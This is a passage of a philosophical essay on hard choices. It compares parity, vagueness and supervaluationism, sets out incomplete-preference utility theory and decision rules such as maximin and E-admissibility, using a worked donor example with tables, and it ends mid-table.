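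An obvious answer is that it is rational to choose any option that is not worse than the alternative, and incomparable options are not worse than each other. Chang replies that "not worse" justifies a choice only when we reach that verdict by comparing the options, not when it is true merely because comparison has failed. It is hard to assess that distinction without already having a view on whether reason can guide choices between incomparable things. In any case, the argument doesn't count against vagueness, because a borderline comparison need not be a failed one.

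### What parity could be

Many people find it puzzling that two things could be comparable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang thinks this is because they model value on quantities such as weight. She proposes looking at whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them and whether it has any size. The difference in taste between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet and is large. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. She claims that the difference between the sorbet and apple pie has some size but favours neither, and she calls this parity. It can arise when two things are similar in overall value but have very different qualities, like two essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but derivative.

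This explains what parity would be, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether two particular things are on a par. Chang allows that options with very different qualities may sometimes be exactly equal. To show that a given pair is not equal, she returns to the small-improvement argument, which doesn't easily rule out vagueness.

Derek Parfit similarly said that his First Poet and his Novelist could be "roughly equal", or, as he later put it, imprecisely equally good. He thought that even someone who knew all the facts would find the two writers' merits only imprecisely comparable. He did not mean that the comparison is vague.

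In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang distinguishes two common assumptions about value. The first is that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only basic relations. The second is that when one thing is better than another by some amount, a scale of units can measure that amount. She reads Parfit as giving up only the second. Chang agrees that one thing can be far better than another without any unit to measure the difference, but she gives up the first assumption too.

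Chang argues that imprecise equality is not a kind of equality, and Parfit's example suggests why. The First Poet is imprecisely equal to the Novelist, who is imprecisely equal to the Second Poet, yet the Second Poet is better than the First. If these were real equalities, the two poets would be equal as well. She therefore thinks that Parfit should accept a fourth relation. For someone awarding the prize, what the relation is called makes little difference, since on either account neither writer is better and a small improvement to one need not make that writer better than the other.

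Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz make parity less mysterious by defining it in terms of preference. They start from a fitting-attitude account of value, on which a thing's value depends on which attitudes towards it are appropriate. Roughly, X is better than Y if a rational person must prefer X to Y, and the two are on a par if a rational person may prefer either.

Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. In *Value relations* (2008), Rabinowicz accepts the basic idea but finds the ranges inadequate. One problem is that two options' ranges can overlap even when everyone should prefer the same option. If the permissible strengths run from 4 to 8 for a career in law and from 5 to 9 for the same career with better pay, the ranges seem to allow someone to value law at 7 and better-paid law at 6.

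Rabinowicz avoids this by considering whole preference orderings. Suppose that only two orderings of Raz's careers are permissible, here with the best first:

- better-paid law, law, clarinet
- clarinet, better-paid law, law

Both rankings put better-paid law above law, so better-paid law is better. They differ on whether the clarinet ranks above or below either legal career, so the clarinet is on a par with each. No assignment of a single number to each option could reproduce this pattern of judgements.

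The model also allows many other relations. Someone comparing X and Y can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have a gap, meaning none of these attitudes. One or more of these four responses may be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. If only preferring X is permissible, X is better. If only indifference is permissible, X and Y are equally good. Four of the combinations count as parity because they include both opposite preferences, with or without indifference or a gap. If only a gap is permissible, X and Y are most naturally considered incomparable.

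Gustafsson objects to these definitions on grammatical grounds. "Better" is the comparative of "good", but "such that rationality requires preferring it" is not the comparative of anything. G. E. Moore made a similar complaint about Franz Brentano in 1903, arguing that if "good" means "worthy of love", then "better" ought to mean "more worthy of love", not "worthy of more love". The objection may be a problem for a definition of the word, but it matters less if the account is only a guide to when one thing is better than another.

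Someone who thinks "better career" is vague could list the same two orderings but would interpret them differently. Rabinowicz treats both as fully acceptable preferences. On the vagueness view, they are rival accounts of which career is better, each making the phrase precise in a different way, and nothing settles which is correct.

Vagueness and parity can also be combined. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, and shows how to add vagueness to a model of this kind, for example by letting it be vague whether a certain ordering is permissible. Suppose that every clearly permissible ordering puts the $400,000 banking job above the philosophy job, and that one borderline ordering puts it below. Then the banking job is definitely not worse, and it is indeterminate whether it is better or on a par.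 This violates the collapsing principle, but the description seems coherent, so someone who believes in parity can reasonably accept that its boundaries are vague.

### What remains after the choice

Chang also objects that vagueness can't account for what a hard choice is like after it has been made. Williams illustrates the objection in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. You owe an acquaintance money, but your home village has an urgent need that everyone else is ignoring, and you can help only by defaulting. If you repay the debt, you in effect give debts a certain weight against emergencies. Chang accepts that this is permissible, but holds that there is still a real question about which weighting you ought to have adopted. Williams calls the lasting perplexity about whether you did the right thing a "resolutional remainder".

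According to Chang, settling a borderline case leaves no further question. She imagines that Jack has to sort people into two piles, those of whom "bald" is true and those of whom it is false, and that Herbert is a borderline case. Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair, so once he has put Herbert in a pile, he has nothing more to wonder about. Chang also argues that if it were merely indeterminate what you should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard.

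Williams replies that Jack is untroubled because nothing important depends on where Herbert goes, and he offers a case with higher stakes. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body just enough to make it indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha will receive a holiday and other goods beforehand, and she has to decide whether Omega or a stranger, Beta, will do forced labour in return. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she ought to choose Omega, who will have enjoyed the goods. If she isn't, someone else will have to work for her pleasures whichever she chooses, and she ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less.

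This is only a borderline case of "same person". Still, it would seem callous for Alpha to flip a coin, and whatever she chose, she might well keep wondering whether it was right. The case also passes the small-improvement test, since letting Beta off an hour's work would not settle what Alpha should do.

Williams argues that the unease arises because Alpha, in acting, commits herself to a judgement for which she has no grounds, such as that she is Omega. Someone else in her position could reach the opposite judgement by the same method, and Alpha would have to say that this person was wrong. She therefore has to regard the method as unreliable, and so will be tempted to reopen the question. By contrast, someone who faces a tie, such as being able to rescue only one of two cats from a fire, may feel terrible about the other cat but has no reason to wonder whether it was the one to save.

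Alpha's predicament is far-fetched, but it answers the objection as Chang states it. If Alpha is troubled for the reasons Williams gives, unease after a hard choice is not evidence against vagueness. Both philosophers rely on the intuition that a coin toss would be inappropriate, though Williams accepts that some readers will not share his verdicts on such cases.

The remainder is also something of a problem for parity. If two careers are on a par and you may take either, then neither was the one you ought to have taken. If you accept that, it is unclear why the question of which one you ought to have taken should still trouble you. Williams notes that Chang's claim about the remainder is in tension with her claim that both options are permissible.

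### Commitment

Chang thinks that when our given reasons for different options are on a par, we can create what she calls will-based reasons by committing ourselves to some feature of an option. Given reasons, which are most of the reasons we have, come from facts that don't depend on our will. For example, a career in philosophy would be intellectually exciting and one in law would be financially secure. If you commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, the excitement becomes a reason for you in a new way, and you may then have most reason to be a philosopher. Someone else in the same position could commit to the security of law and have most reason to be a lawyer.

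She uses "commitment" to mean something like what people do when they put themselves behind a spouse's needs or a political cause. Unlike a promise, it doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and you can withdraw it a moment later if you find you no longer stand behind it. She thinks that without such a power we could only discover our reasons and obey them, and our agency would play no part in determining what we have most reason to do. The power is limited because given reasons come first, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it.

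Commitment is optional. You can instead drift into a career because it is the easiest path or will please your parents, without committing to any feature of it. Chang considers drifting rational too, since it goes against none of your given reasons. But over time, a person who commits makes herself into someone with reasons of her own.

This may count the same consideration twice, since the excitement of philosophy was already weighed when the careers were judged to be on a par. Chang makes a similar complaint against Raz, who thinks that pears and bananas can be incomparable and that wanting the pear can then make it rational to choose it. She says that either the desire was relevant from the start or bringing it in changes the choice. She defends her own view by arguing that reasons differ by source as well as by content, so one fact can supply two reasons if one of them comes from the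 will. This defence is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already believe that the will can be a source of reasons.

Another worry is that the reasons are still on a par when a person commits, so nothing favours one commitment over the other. In that sense, committing is as arbitrary as tossing a coin. Chang would presumably answer that committing, unlike tossing a coin, involves standing for something. That difference may be important in how people lead their lives, but it doesn't make one commitment better supported than the other.

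Commitment is probably not unique to parity, either. Someone who believes that "better career" is vague can also commit to intellectual excitement, and from then on give it more weight than the word "better" requires. If people can create reasons, it is hard to see why they couldn't do so when a comparison is vague. Andersson and Herlitz make a similar point in the introduction to their 2022 collection, *Value Incommensurability*, without taking sides between vagueness, parity and incomparability. They suggest that when a moral code fails to determine what to do, there is room for individual freedom and for other criteria, such as which option best fits one's earlier choices.

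### What the dispute changes for an agent that must act

The two views have similar implications for a single choice. If the clarinet, law and better-paid law are all available, law is ruled out because better-paid law is definitely better. Neither view identifies either of the other two as best, and neither gives a reason for more research.

The two accounts differ about how the agent should regard its choice. If the two careers are on a par, both are definitely permissible, and two people who choose differently can both be right. If the comparison is vague, it is unsettled which career was the right one to choose, and each person may think the other chose wrongly, although no neutral observer could say so. An agent that has to justify its choices to others would therefore be in a stronger position if the options were on a par.

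On either view, an agent that wants a single answer needs something further, such as a commitment or a tie-breaking rule. Herlitz (2019) shows that adding a secondary criterion risks inconsistency, whether the options are vague, on a par or incommensurable in some other way. Suppose Raz's chooser first discards any career that is worse than another on offer, then accepts whichever remaining offer arrived first. A law firm's offer arrived on Monday, the clarinet offer on Tuesday, and an offer for the same law career at better pay on Wednesday. With all three available, she would discard Monday's offer because Wednesday's is better, and choose the clarinet because it came before Wednesday's offer. If the better-paying firm then withdraws, she no longer has a reason to discard Monday's offer, so she switches from the clarinet to law, even though she was going to turn down the offer that was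 withdrawn.

This problem arises because the tie-breaking rule doesn't use the one ranking she does have, that better-paid law is better than law. If she had settled on a single ranking of all three careers that respected this judgement, losing an offer she was going to decline would not have changed her choice. Some philosophers treat a vague word as having many possible precise meanings, and set conditions on which of those meanings are admissible. Herlitz suggests restricting secondary criteria with similar conditions.

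## How can a vague goal be treated as a set of precise goals?

Broome and others who trace hard comparisons to vagueness often rely on supervaluationism. On this view, an admissible precisification of a vague claim is a way of making its vague words precise that is consistent with everything their meaning settles. The claim is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. A vague goal can then be treated as a set of precise goals, and one option is definitely better than another if it is better on every goal in the set.

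### From "bald" to goals

Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* explains supervaluationism with the word "bald". On one precisification, or way of making the word precise, anyone with 5,739 hairs or fewer is bald, and on another the limit is 5,738. A man with no hair is bald on every precisification, so it is true that he is bald. A man with 500,000 hairs is bald on none. A man with exactly 5,739 hairs is bald on some and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether he is bald.

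Some claims about this last man are still true whichever limit one picks. He is either bald or not bald, and if he is bald, so is a man with one hair fewer.

The view also offers an answer to the sorites puzzle about heaps. Every precisification of "heap" sets a smallest number of grains, so on each one, taking away a single grain at some point turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. The drawback is that "some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap" comes out true, although this isn't true of any particular number.

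Numbers can be vague too, as in Mahtani's example of a resting heart rate. Your heart beats at one rate when you lie in a cool room and at a slightly different rate when you sit in a warm one, and both count as resting. Your resting heart rate is at least 20 beats a minute, but it is indeterminate whether it is exactly 75.384. A doctor can still use the rate in a diagnosis. The value a goal assigns to an option could be vague in the same way.

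### A donor with two aims

Suppose a donor wants to support art and relieve homelessness, and scores every project on both. A project is worth *w* × art + (1 − *w*) × relief, where *w* is the weight on art. The donor's goal settles that *w* is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7 but doesn't settle where. (Williams uses a similar model for a choice between an arts charity and a homelessness charity.)

Project A scores 8 on art and 4 on relief, so it is worth 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 4*w*. Project B scores 5 and 8, so it is worth 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 3*w*. A is better only if 4 + 4*w* is greater than 8 − 3*w*, which means *w* must be above 4/7 (about 0.571). Some admissible weights are above 4/7 and some are below, so it is indeterminate which project is better.

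A slightly improved version of A, called A+, scores 8.2 on art and 4.2 on relief. It is worth 4.2 + 4*w*, which is 0.2 more than A at every weight, so A+ is definitely better than A. But A+ is better than B only if *w* is above about 0.543, so whether it is better than B is also indeterminate.

| Weight on art | A | A+ | B | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.60 | 5.80 | 6.80 | B, A+, A |
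| 0.55 | 6.20 | 6.40 | 6.35 | A+, B, A |
| 0.70 | 6.80 | 7.00 | 5.90 | A+, A, B |

This is the small-improvement pattern. A is 1.2 points behind B at one end of the range of weights and 0.9 ahead at the other, so a gain of 0.2 is too small to put either option ahead across the whole range. A gain of more than 1.2 on both scores would be enough, but if the range were wider, even a large improvement might not be.

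Like the scores for the sorbet and the pie, the pattern isn't evidence of a gap in value, because at every weight A is better than B, worse than B or exactly equal to it.

The range still settles many comparisons. For example, a project that scores 6 on art and 3 on relief does better than B on art, but it would be worth more overall only if *w* were above 0.83, which is outside the range, so B is definitely better. The difference in value between two projects changes at a constant rate as *w* rises, so a project that is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.7 is ahead everywhere between. Definite betterness is also transitive, because if one project beats a second at every weight, and the second beats a third at every weight, the first also beats the third at every weight. What the donor should do about A and B depends on a further rule for choosing when the weights give different results.

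### Incomplete preferences as sets of utilities

Economists arrived at similar sets by asking how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries still holds if preferences need not be complete, rather than by starting from vagueness.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to theirs. With a finite number of prizes, and preferences that are transitive and meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, some utility function gives a higher expected utility to the preferred lottery whenever the agent has a preference, and equal expected utilities whenever the agent is indifferent. As in Dean's similar result, the numbers don't reveal where the gaps are. For the donor, setting *w* at 0.5 gives such a function, but it values B at 6.5 and A at 6, although the donor has no preference between them. (In a correction, Aumann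 (1964) reported that another of the paper's theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a continuity assumption is strengthened.)

A set of functions can show the gaps as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), prove that an agent's preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation if they meet the standard conditions other than completeness. This means that there is a set of utility functions such that the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. The assumptions are:

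- The possible prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so does every sum of money from nothing to £1,000.
- Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
- Mixing in the same third prize doesn't change a preference. If the donor prefers A+ to A, the donor must also prefer an even chance of A+ or B to an even chance of A or B. This condition is called independence.
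- Preferences are continuous. If one lottery stays at least as good as another through a series of ever smaller adjustments to both, it is still at least as good at the limit of the series.

The set is unique only if we count sets that produce the same preferences as equivalent. The donor's preferences would be the same if the only admissible weights were 0.4 and 0.7, because whatever is better at both of those weights is better at every weight between them. But a supervaluationist may need to distinguish the two sets. The claim "A+ is better than B and B is better than A" is true at 0.55, so it is indeterminate if 0.55 is admissible, but it is false if only 0.4 and 0.7 are. We can't tell from preferences between lotteries which set is the right one.

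The two definitions also differ slightly over ties. If A gained exactly 1.2 points on both scores, it would tie with B at a weight of 0.4 and beat B at every other admissible weight. Under the economists' definition, the donor strictly prefers the improved A, because it is never worse than B and sometimes better. Under the supervaluationist's definition, the improved A is definitely at least as good as B but not definitely better.

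The theorem shows that a set of precise utilities can describe preferences with gaps, but it doesn't show that vagueness caused the gaps. Weirich offers another interpretation in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*. A graduate considering medical school may be unable to put a number on the appeal of life as a physician. Weirich holds that the graduate's attitude is itself definite, and that only the number representing it is indeterminate. He also holds that the imprecision may last until the graduate gains new experience, since reflection can't make up for a lack of it.

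### Why every precisification has to count

The donor might think it too strict to require that A beat B at every admissible weight, and propose that a majority of the weights should be enough. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, study all such proposals together. They start with several "perspectives", each of which assigns true or false to every sentence in some collection in a logically consistent way. They then ask how overall truth could depend on truth from each perspective.

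Accepting every claim that is true at a majority of weights, and denying every claim that is false at a majority, can lead to inconsistency. Suppose the donor considers only the weights 0.45, 0.56 and 0.65. "A+ is better than B" is true at the last two, and "B is better than A" is true at the first two. The claims are true together only at 0.56, so their conjunction is false at the other two weights. The donor would therefore have to accept each claim but deny that both are true.

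List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of perspectives (unrestricted domain).
- Whatever follows logically from overall truths is itself an overall truth (consequence-closed truth).
- If all the perspectives are the same on every sentence, the overall result is the same too (global unanimity preservation).
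- Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives make that sentence true (sentence-wise independence).
- For each perspective, there is some situation in which changing it would change the overall result (sensitivity).

The theorem assumes that there are at least two perspectives, and that the collection of sentences contains the negation of each of its sentences and the conjunction of any two. It also holds for infinitely many perspectives, which is the case if every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is admissible.

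The proof shows why majority support isn't enough to make a sentence true. By independence, each sentence has certain groups of perspectives whose support is enough to make it true, and the other conditions imply that these groups are the same for every sentence. Suppose one such group supports one sentence and another such group supports a second. Both sentences are then true, so their conjunction must be true, even if only the perspectives in both groups support it. The support of the overlap is therefore also enough. With a finite number of perspectives, repeating this step leads to a smallest group whose support is always enough, which makes any perspective outside it irrelevant. Sensitivity rules out irrelevant perspectives, so the smallest group must include every perspective.

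Different critics would drop different conditions. Subvaluationists, who think a sentence is true if it is true from at least one perspective, have to give up consequence-closed truth. List and colleagues show that subvaluationism is the only view that satisfies the other four conditions and a mirror image of this one. Under subvaluationism, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both true, though it isn't true that each is better than the other. That seems a poor basis for action, because learning that B is better would no longer give the donor grounds to deny that A is.

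If we instead require only that the overall truths be consistent, and not that everything they imply is also true, a large enough majority of perspectives suffices. In the donor's example, the three claims "A+ is better than B", "B is better than A" and "these are not both true" are inconsistent together, though any two of them are consistent. If no larger set of claims is inconsistent only when all its members are taken together, a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, because any three majorities of that size share a perspective. In general, the majority must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of claims in the largest such set. As the claims become more complicated, the required majority approaches unanimity.

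Critics object to independence because it separates the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of its parts. For a supervaluationist, "the king is bald or not bald" is true even when neither half is. In an alternative called Strong Kleene logic, an "or" sentence has no truth value if neither of its parts has one. Under this logic, the donor would usually have to treat "If A is better than B, then A+ is better than B" as indeterminate because both its parts are, even though the whole sentence is true at every weight.

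Epistemicists, who believe that one precisification is correct even if nobody can tell which, would drop the sensitivity condition. List and colleagues show that if there are finitely many perspectives and every sentence must be true or false overall, the remaining conditions allow only methods in which a single perspective determines which sentences are true overall. They note that the same result yields Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which states that only a dictatorial method of combining people's rankings can meet certain minimal conditions.

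Of the two remaining conditions, hardly anyone would reject unanimity preservation, but the donor has a reason to question unrestricted domain, because the admissible weights lie on a single line. Each simple comparison between projects is true on one side of some threshold, so majorities are consistent, and the middle weight, 0.55, determines the ranking A+, B, A. But this works only for simple comparisons, as the example of the conjunction showed. It may also fail for a goal with several vague parts, because its precisifications may not lie on a line.

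So one can accept the theorem without being a supervaluationist, but only by giving up at least one of its conditions. For an agent deciding what to do, the hardest condition to give up seems to be that truth is closed under consequence, because practical reasoning often combines several claims about which option is better.

### Who fixes the set?

None of this determines which weights are admissible. For ordinary words, usage does much to determine which precise meanings are admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that people judge a precisification of a borderline case by how simple and fruitful it is and how well it preserves clear cases, since they cannot judge it by whether it is true. An age limit for "child" that excluded toddlers would therefore be a bad one.

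The donor's clear cases are trades between art and relief. If art has a weight of 0.4, a point of art is worth two-thirds of a point of relief, and at 0.7 it is worth two and a third points. A range of 0.4 to 0.7 therefore means that the donor would definitely give up half a point of relief for a point of art, but definitely not three points. A donor who was sure of no such trades would have to allow every weight from 0 to 1, and then one project would be definitely better than another only if it scored higher on both art and relief.

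A set derived in this way summarises the donor's judgements but can't justify them. It also depends on the formula, so if the donor isn't sure that value is a weighted sum, the set should include other formulas too. For example, extra art may matter less once there is plenty of it. Adding a precisification may remove a definite comparison but never creates one.

A more serious difficulty is deciding where the set begins and ends. If A's scores each rise by 1.3, the improved project beats B at any weight above about 0.386. It is definitely better if the admissible weights start at 0.4, but not if they start at 0.38. The donor's goal seems unlikely to determine which starting point is right. Philosophers call it higher-order vagueness when it is unclear where the unclear cases begin. Twilight, for instance, is a borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight starts.

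Mahtani answers that "admissible precisification" is itself vague, and that supervaluationists can apply the same theory to it. The words they use to do so will also be vague, and so on without end, but she doesn't think this is obviously a problem. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. As evidence, they point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that repeating "borderline" is confusing but not meaningless.

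Giving claims degrees of truth may not help either. Halpern (2018) observes in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* that "true to degree 0.3" is a precise notion, and doubts that replacing a vague claim with a continuum of precise ones solves the problem.

Mahtani thinks that sharp edges are worse for theories in which a set replaces the single number. Her target is imprecise probabilism, on which a rational person's confidence in a claim (say, that a neighbour has a tin of sardines) corresponds to a set of probabilities. If it is implausible that the person has one exact probability, it is also implausible that the set has exact limits. A set of sets would face the same objection. A supervaluationist can keep the simple theory that there is one probability and add that it is vague which one. By the same reasoning, it may be better to describe the donor as having one vague weight than a set of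 weights that runs from exactly 0.4 to exactly 0.7.

Describing the donor this way also makes it easier to compare people. A second donor may have an equally vague goal, with a range of weights that overlaps the first's. It can still be definitely true that the first donor cares more about art, because each precisification fixes both donors' weights on art together, and the first donor's may be higher in every one. Giving each donor a separate set would require an additional rule for comparing the sets.

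The donor can test each verdict on a wider range, such as 0.35 to 0.75. B still easily beats the project that scored 6 and 3. But the 1.3-point improvement to A no longer settles the matter, so the donor shouldn't put much trust in the claim that it does.

### Can some weight be correct, but no particular one?

According to supervaluationism, it is true that exactly one weight is correct, since each precisification selects one. But it is not true of any particular weight that it is the correct one. Williams accepts both claims about his two charities. Many people find this hard to understand, because an existence claim normally seems to be true only if some instance of it is true.

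The example of resting heart rate makes the combination more believable. It would be odd to tell a doctor that you have no resting heart rate, and equally odd to insist that it is 75.384 and not 75.385. Saying that you have one seems to mean little more than that each acceptable way of measuring it would give a single result. If "some weight is correct" means equally little, it is harmless, because it doesn't imply that the donor could have discovered the weight with more effort, as the epistemicist's idea of a hidden fact can suggest.

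But then the claim can't support much either, and it is a weak reason to think that one of A and B must really be better or that they are exactly equal. Someone who wants to avoid the claim can follow Weirich and use the set to represent attitudes, without believing that any weight in it is correct.

### Parity theorists can use the same set

Those who believe in parity can keep the donor's weights and the arithmetic. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) build on Rabinowicz's earlier model, in which one option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering. They suggest that each admissible way of weighing the relevant criteria produces one such ordering. The donor's weights produce the three orderings in the table and two more with ties. All five rank A+ above A, so A+ is better than A. They differ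 in how they rank A and B, so A and B are incommensurable.

They conclude from this that "A is better" is false, whereas a supervaluationist would say it is unsettled. So "A is better, B is better, or they are equal" is true on the supervaluationist's account and false on theirs.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that incommensurability comes in degrees. People may have no idea whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. They may find it a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose measuring how close one option comes to being better than another by the proportion of permissible orderings that rank it higher. If almost all do, it is "almost better".

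This shows that improving A makes a difference, which the small-improvement pattern alone leaves out. A beats B on about 43 per cent of the range of weights, and A+ beats B on about 52 per cent. But counting the three orderings without ties gives a third and two-thirds instead. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings count for more than others, and they choose how much each counts to fit the value judgements they accept, so the degrees are no more reliable than those judgements.

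"Almost better" also lacks a property that "better" has. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, each listed from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. Yet all three rank 1 above 4. With more options, each can outrank the one before in as large a proportion of orderings as one likes, short of all of them, while the last is still worse than the first. (This can't happen with the donor's projects, because only one weight varies.)

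Hájek and Rabinowicz apply the idea to an argument of Parfit's. It starts with a population of people who have excellent lives. At each step the lives get slightly worse but the population gets much larger, which seems to be an improvement. The last population is enormous, with lives barely worth living, and it seems to follow that it is better than the first. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. To illustrate their reply, Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine populations that listen to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and a local army band. Every permissible ordering has a point at which music becomes muzak, and no number of extra listeners can make up for that loss, but the orderings put the point in different places. Each step is then almost an improvement, and the last population is worse than the first. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls the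 proposal a step forward but argues that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion this way has a serious drawback, because another argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

A believer in vagueness could also use this reply, by treating the orderings as precisifications and replacing "almost better" with "almost determinately better". Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge this and don't claim to refute the vagueness view. They prefer their own account mainly because they think the better option is the one people ought to prefer, and that people can often weigh the relevant considerations differently without making a mistake. They also accept, as Rabinowicz did in earlier work, that it can be vague which orderings are permissible.

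## What should an agent do when the precise versions disagree?

The donor's admissible weights on art run from 0.4 to 0.7 and do not settle whether project A or project B is better. Suppose there is also a project C, which scores 6 on both art and relief and so is worth 6 at every weight. A is better than C only if *w*, the weight on art, is above 0.5, and B is better than C only if *w* is below about 0.667, so neither is definitely better than C. But at every admissible weight at least one of A and B is better than C, so C is never the best of the three. If the donor can fund only one project, the definite comparisons do not settle which, so the donor needs a further rule.

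### What different rules choose

The table gives each project's value at three weights, its lowest value across the range, and its largest regret. A project's regret at a given weight is how far its value falls below the best project's at that weight.

| Project | *w* = 0.40 | *w* = 0.55 | *w* = 0.70 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.60 | 6.20 | 6.80 | 5.60 | 1.20 |
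| B | 6.80 | 6.35 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.80 |

Five rules give four different answers:

- *Choose anything that is not definitely worse than another option.* This allows A, B and C. The economist Amartya Sen called it maximisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with optimisation, which requires an option at least as good as every other. No project here is definitely that good, so optimisation gives the donor no definite answer.
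- *Choose something that is best on some precisification.* This allows A, which is best when *w* is at least 4/7, and B, which is best when *w* is at most 4/7. It rules out C.
- *Choose the highest average value.* If every weight in the range counts equally, a project's average is its value at the middle weight, 0.55, so this picks B.
- *Choose the option whose lowest value is highest (maximin).* This picks C.
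- *Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest (minimax regret).* This also picks C.

The last three rules share a weakness: they compare numbers across different weights, but the donor's goal determines only the rankings at each weight. Dividing every project's value by 1 − *w* preserves those rankings and gives the numbers a natural meaning, as values measured in points of relief. A point of art is then worth *w*/(1 − *w*) points of relief, which ranges from about 0.67 to about 2.33.

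| Project | Rate 0.67 | Rate 1.50 | Rate 2.33 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.33 | 16.00 | 22.67 | 9.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 11.33 | 15.50 | 19.67 | 11.33 | 3.00 |
| C | 10.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 2.67 |

Maximin now picks B and minimax regret picks A. Averaging evenly over the rates, which gives each project's value at the middle rate of 1.5, also picks A. All three results have changed, although the donor's goal is the same. Anyone who uses one of these rules therefore has to justify the choice of scale. Sen's rule and the rule that requires an option to be best at some weight avoid this problem, because they depend only on the ranking at each weight.

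### Could the compromise be the right choice?

The two rules that survive this test give different verdicts on option C. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) considers a similar set of options with two precisifications, where one option ranks second of three on both. One might reject this option because choosing it is a mistake however the vagueness is resolved, or accept it as a hedge because each of the others ranks last on one precisification. Bales finds both thoughts appealing and leaves readers to choose between them.

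The case for hedging relies on an analogy with uncertainty, but the analogy doesn't support choosing C. A person who is unsure what will happen can sensibly take an option they know isn't the best if each of the rivals might be terrible. Now suppose the donor treats the right weight as an unknown number and divides their confidence among the admissible weights. Because a project's value changes at a constant rate as *w* rises, its expected value equals its value at the expected weight. That weight lies within the admissible range, and C isn't best anywhere in that range. So A or B has a higher expected value than C, however the donor divides their confidence. Choosing C requires more caution than ordinary reasoning about uncertainty supports.

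Suppose instead that C were a better compromise, scoring 6.4 on both counts, and that only the weights 0.4 and 0.7 were admissible. C would be 0.4 points behind the best project at each weight, but its average across the two weights would be the highest of the three. Choosing C looks like a reasonable hedge, yet the rule that an option must be best on some precisification forbids it. If the weights in between are admissible too, the improved C is best from about 0.53 to 0.6, and the rule allows it. As the previous section noted, a donor with only the two end weights has the same preferences between lotteries as a donor with the whole range. The rule therefore allows C for one donor and forbids it for the other, although their preferences are identical, which is awkward for anyone who regards the set of weights as a summary of preferences. A supervaluationist can reply that the two donors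 have different goals, since they leave different things unsettled.

Some people will still feel that C is a sensible choice, perhaps because it is the only project that does reasonably well on both counts. Defenders of satisficing hold that an option can be worth choosing because it is good enough. If "good enough" means a score of at least 6 on both art and relief, only C qualifies. But if a donor cares about balance for its own sake, some of the admissible formulas should reward it instead of just taking a weighted sum of art and relief. One such formula ranks projects by their lower score. C is best by that formula, so even the stricter rule would allow it. When a compromise seems right but is best on no precisification, the most likely explanation is that the set of precisifications leaves out something the agent cares about.

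### Caprice and Randomize

Isaac Levi thought that an agent with unresolved conflicts between values may recognise several rankings of the options as permissible, and so have no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses his view alongside the idea of a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. Levi's rule, known as E-admissibility, first keeps every option that some member ranks best. He added a second stage, which chooses from these the option whose lowest value is highest. For the donor, the first stage leaves A and B, and the second picks B, whose lowest value is 5.9 against A's 5.6.

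Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, applies the first stage alone to indeterminacy, under the name Caprice, which he takes from Brian Weatherson. His example is an earlier version of the case of Alpha, who enters a machine (the Cabinet) that makes it indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still her. A broker offers Alpha an investment. If she pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. If she declines, she can spend the money on a last party. She cares only about what happens to herself. Williams gives −100 to her life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the extra years if she survives, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party, which leads to these totals:

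| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
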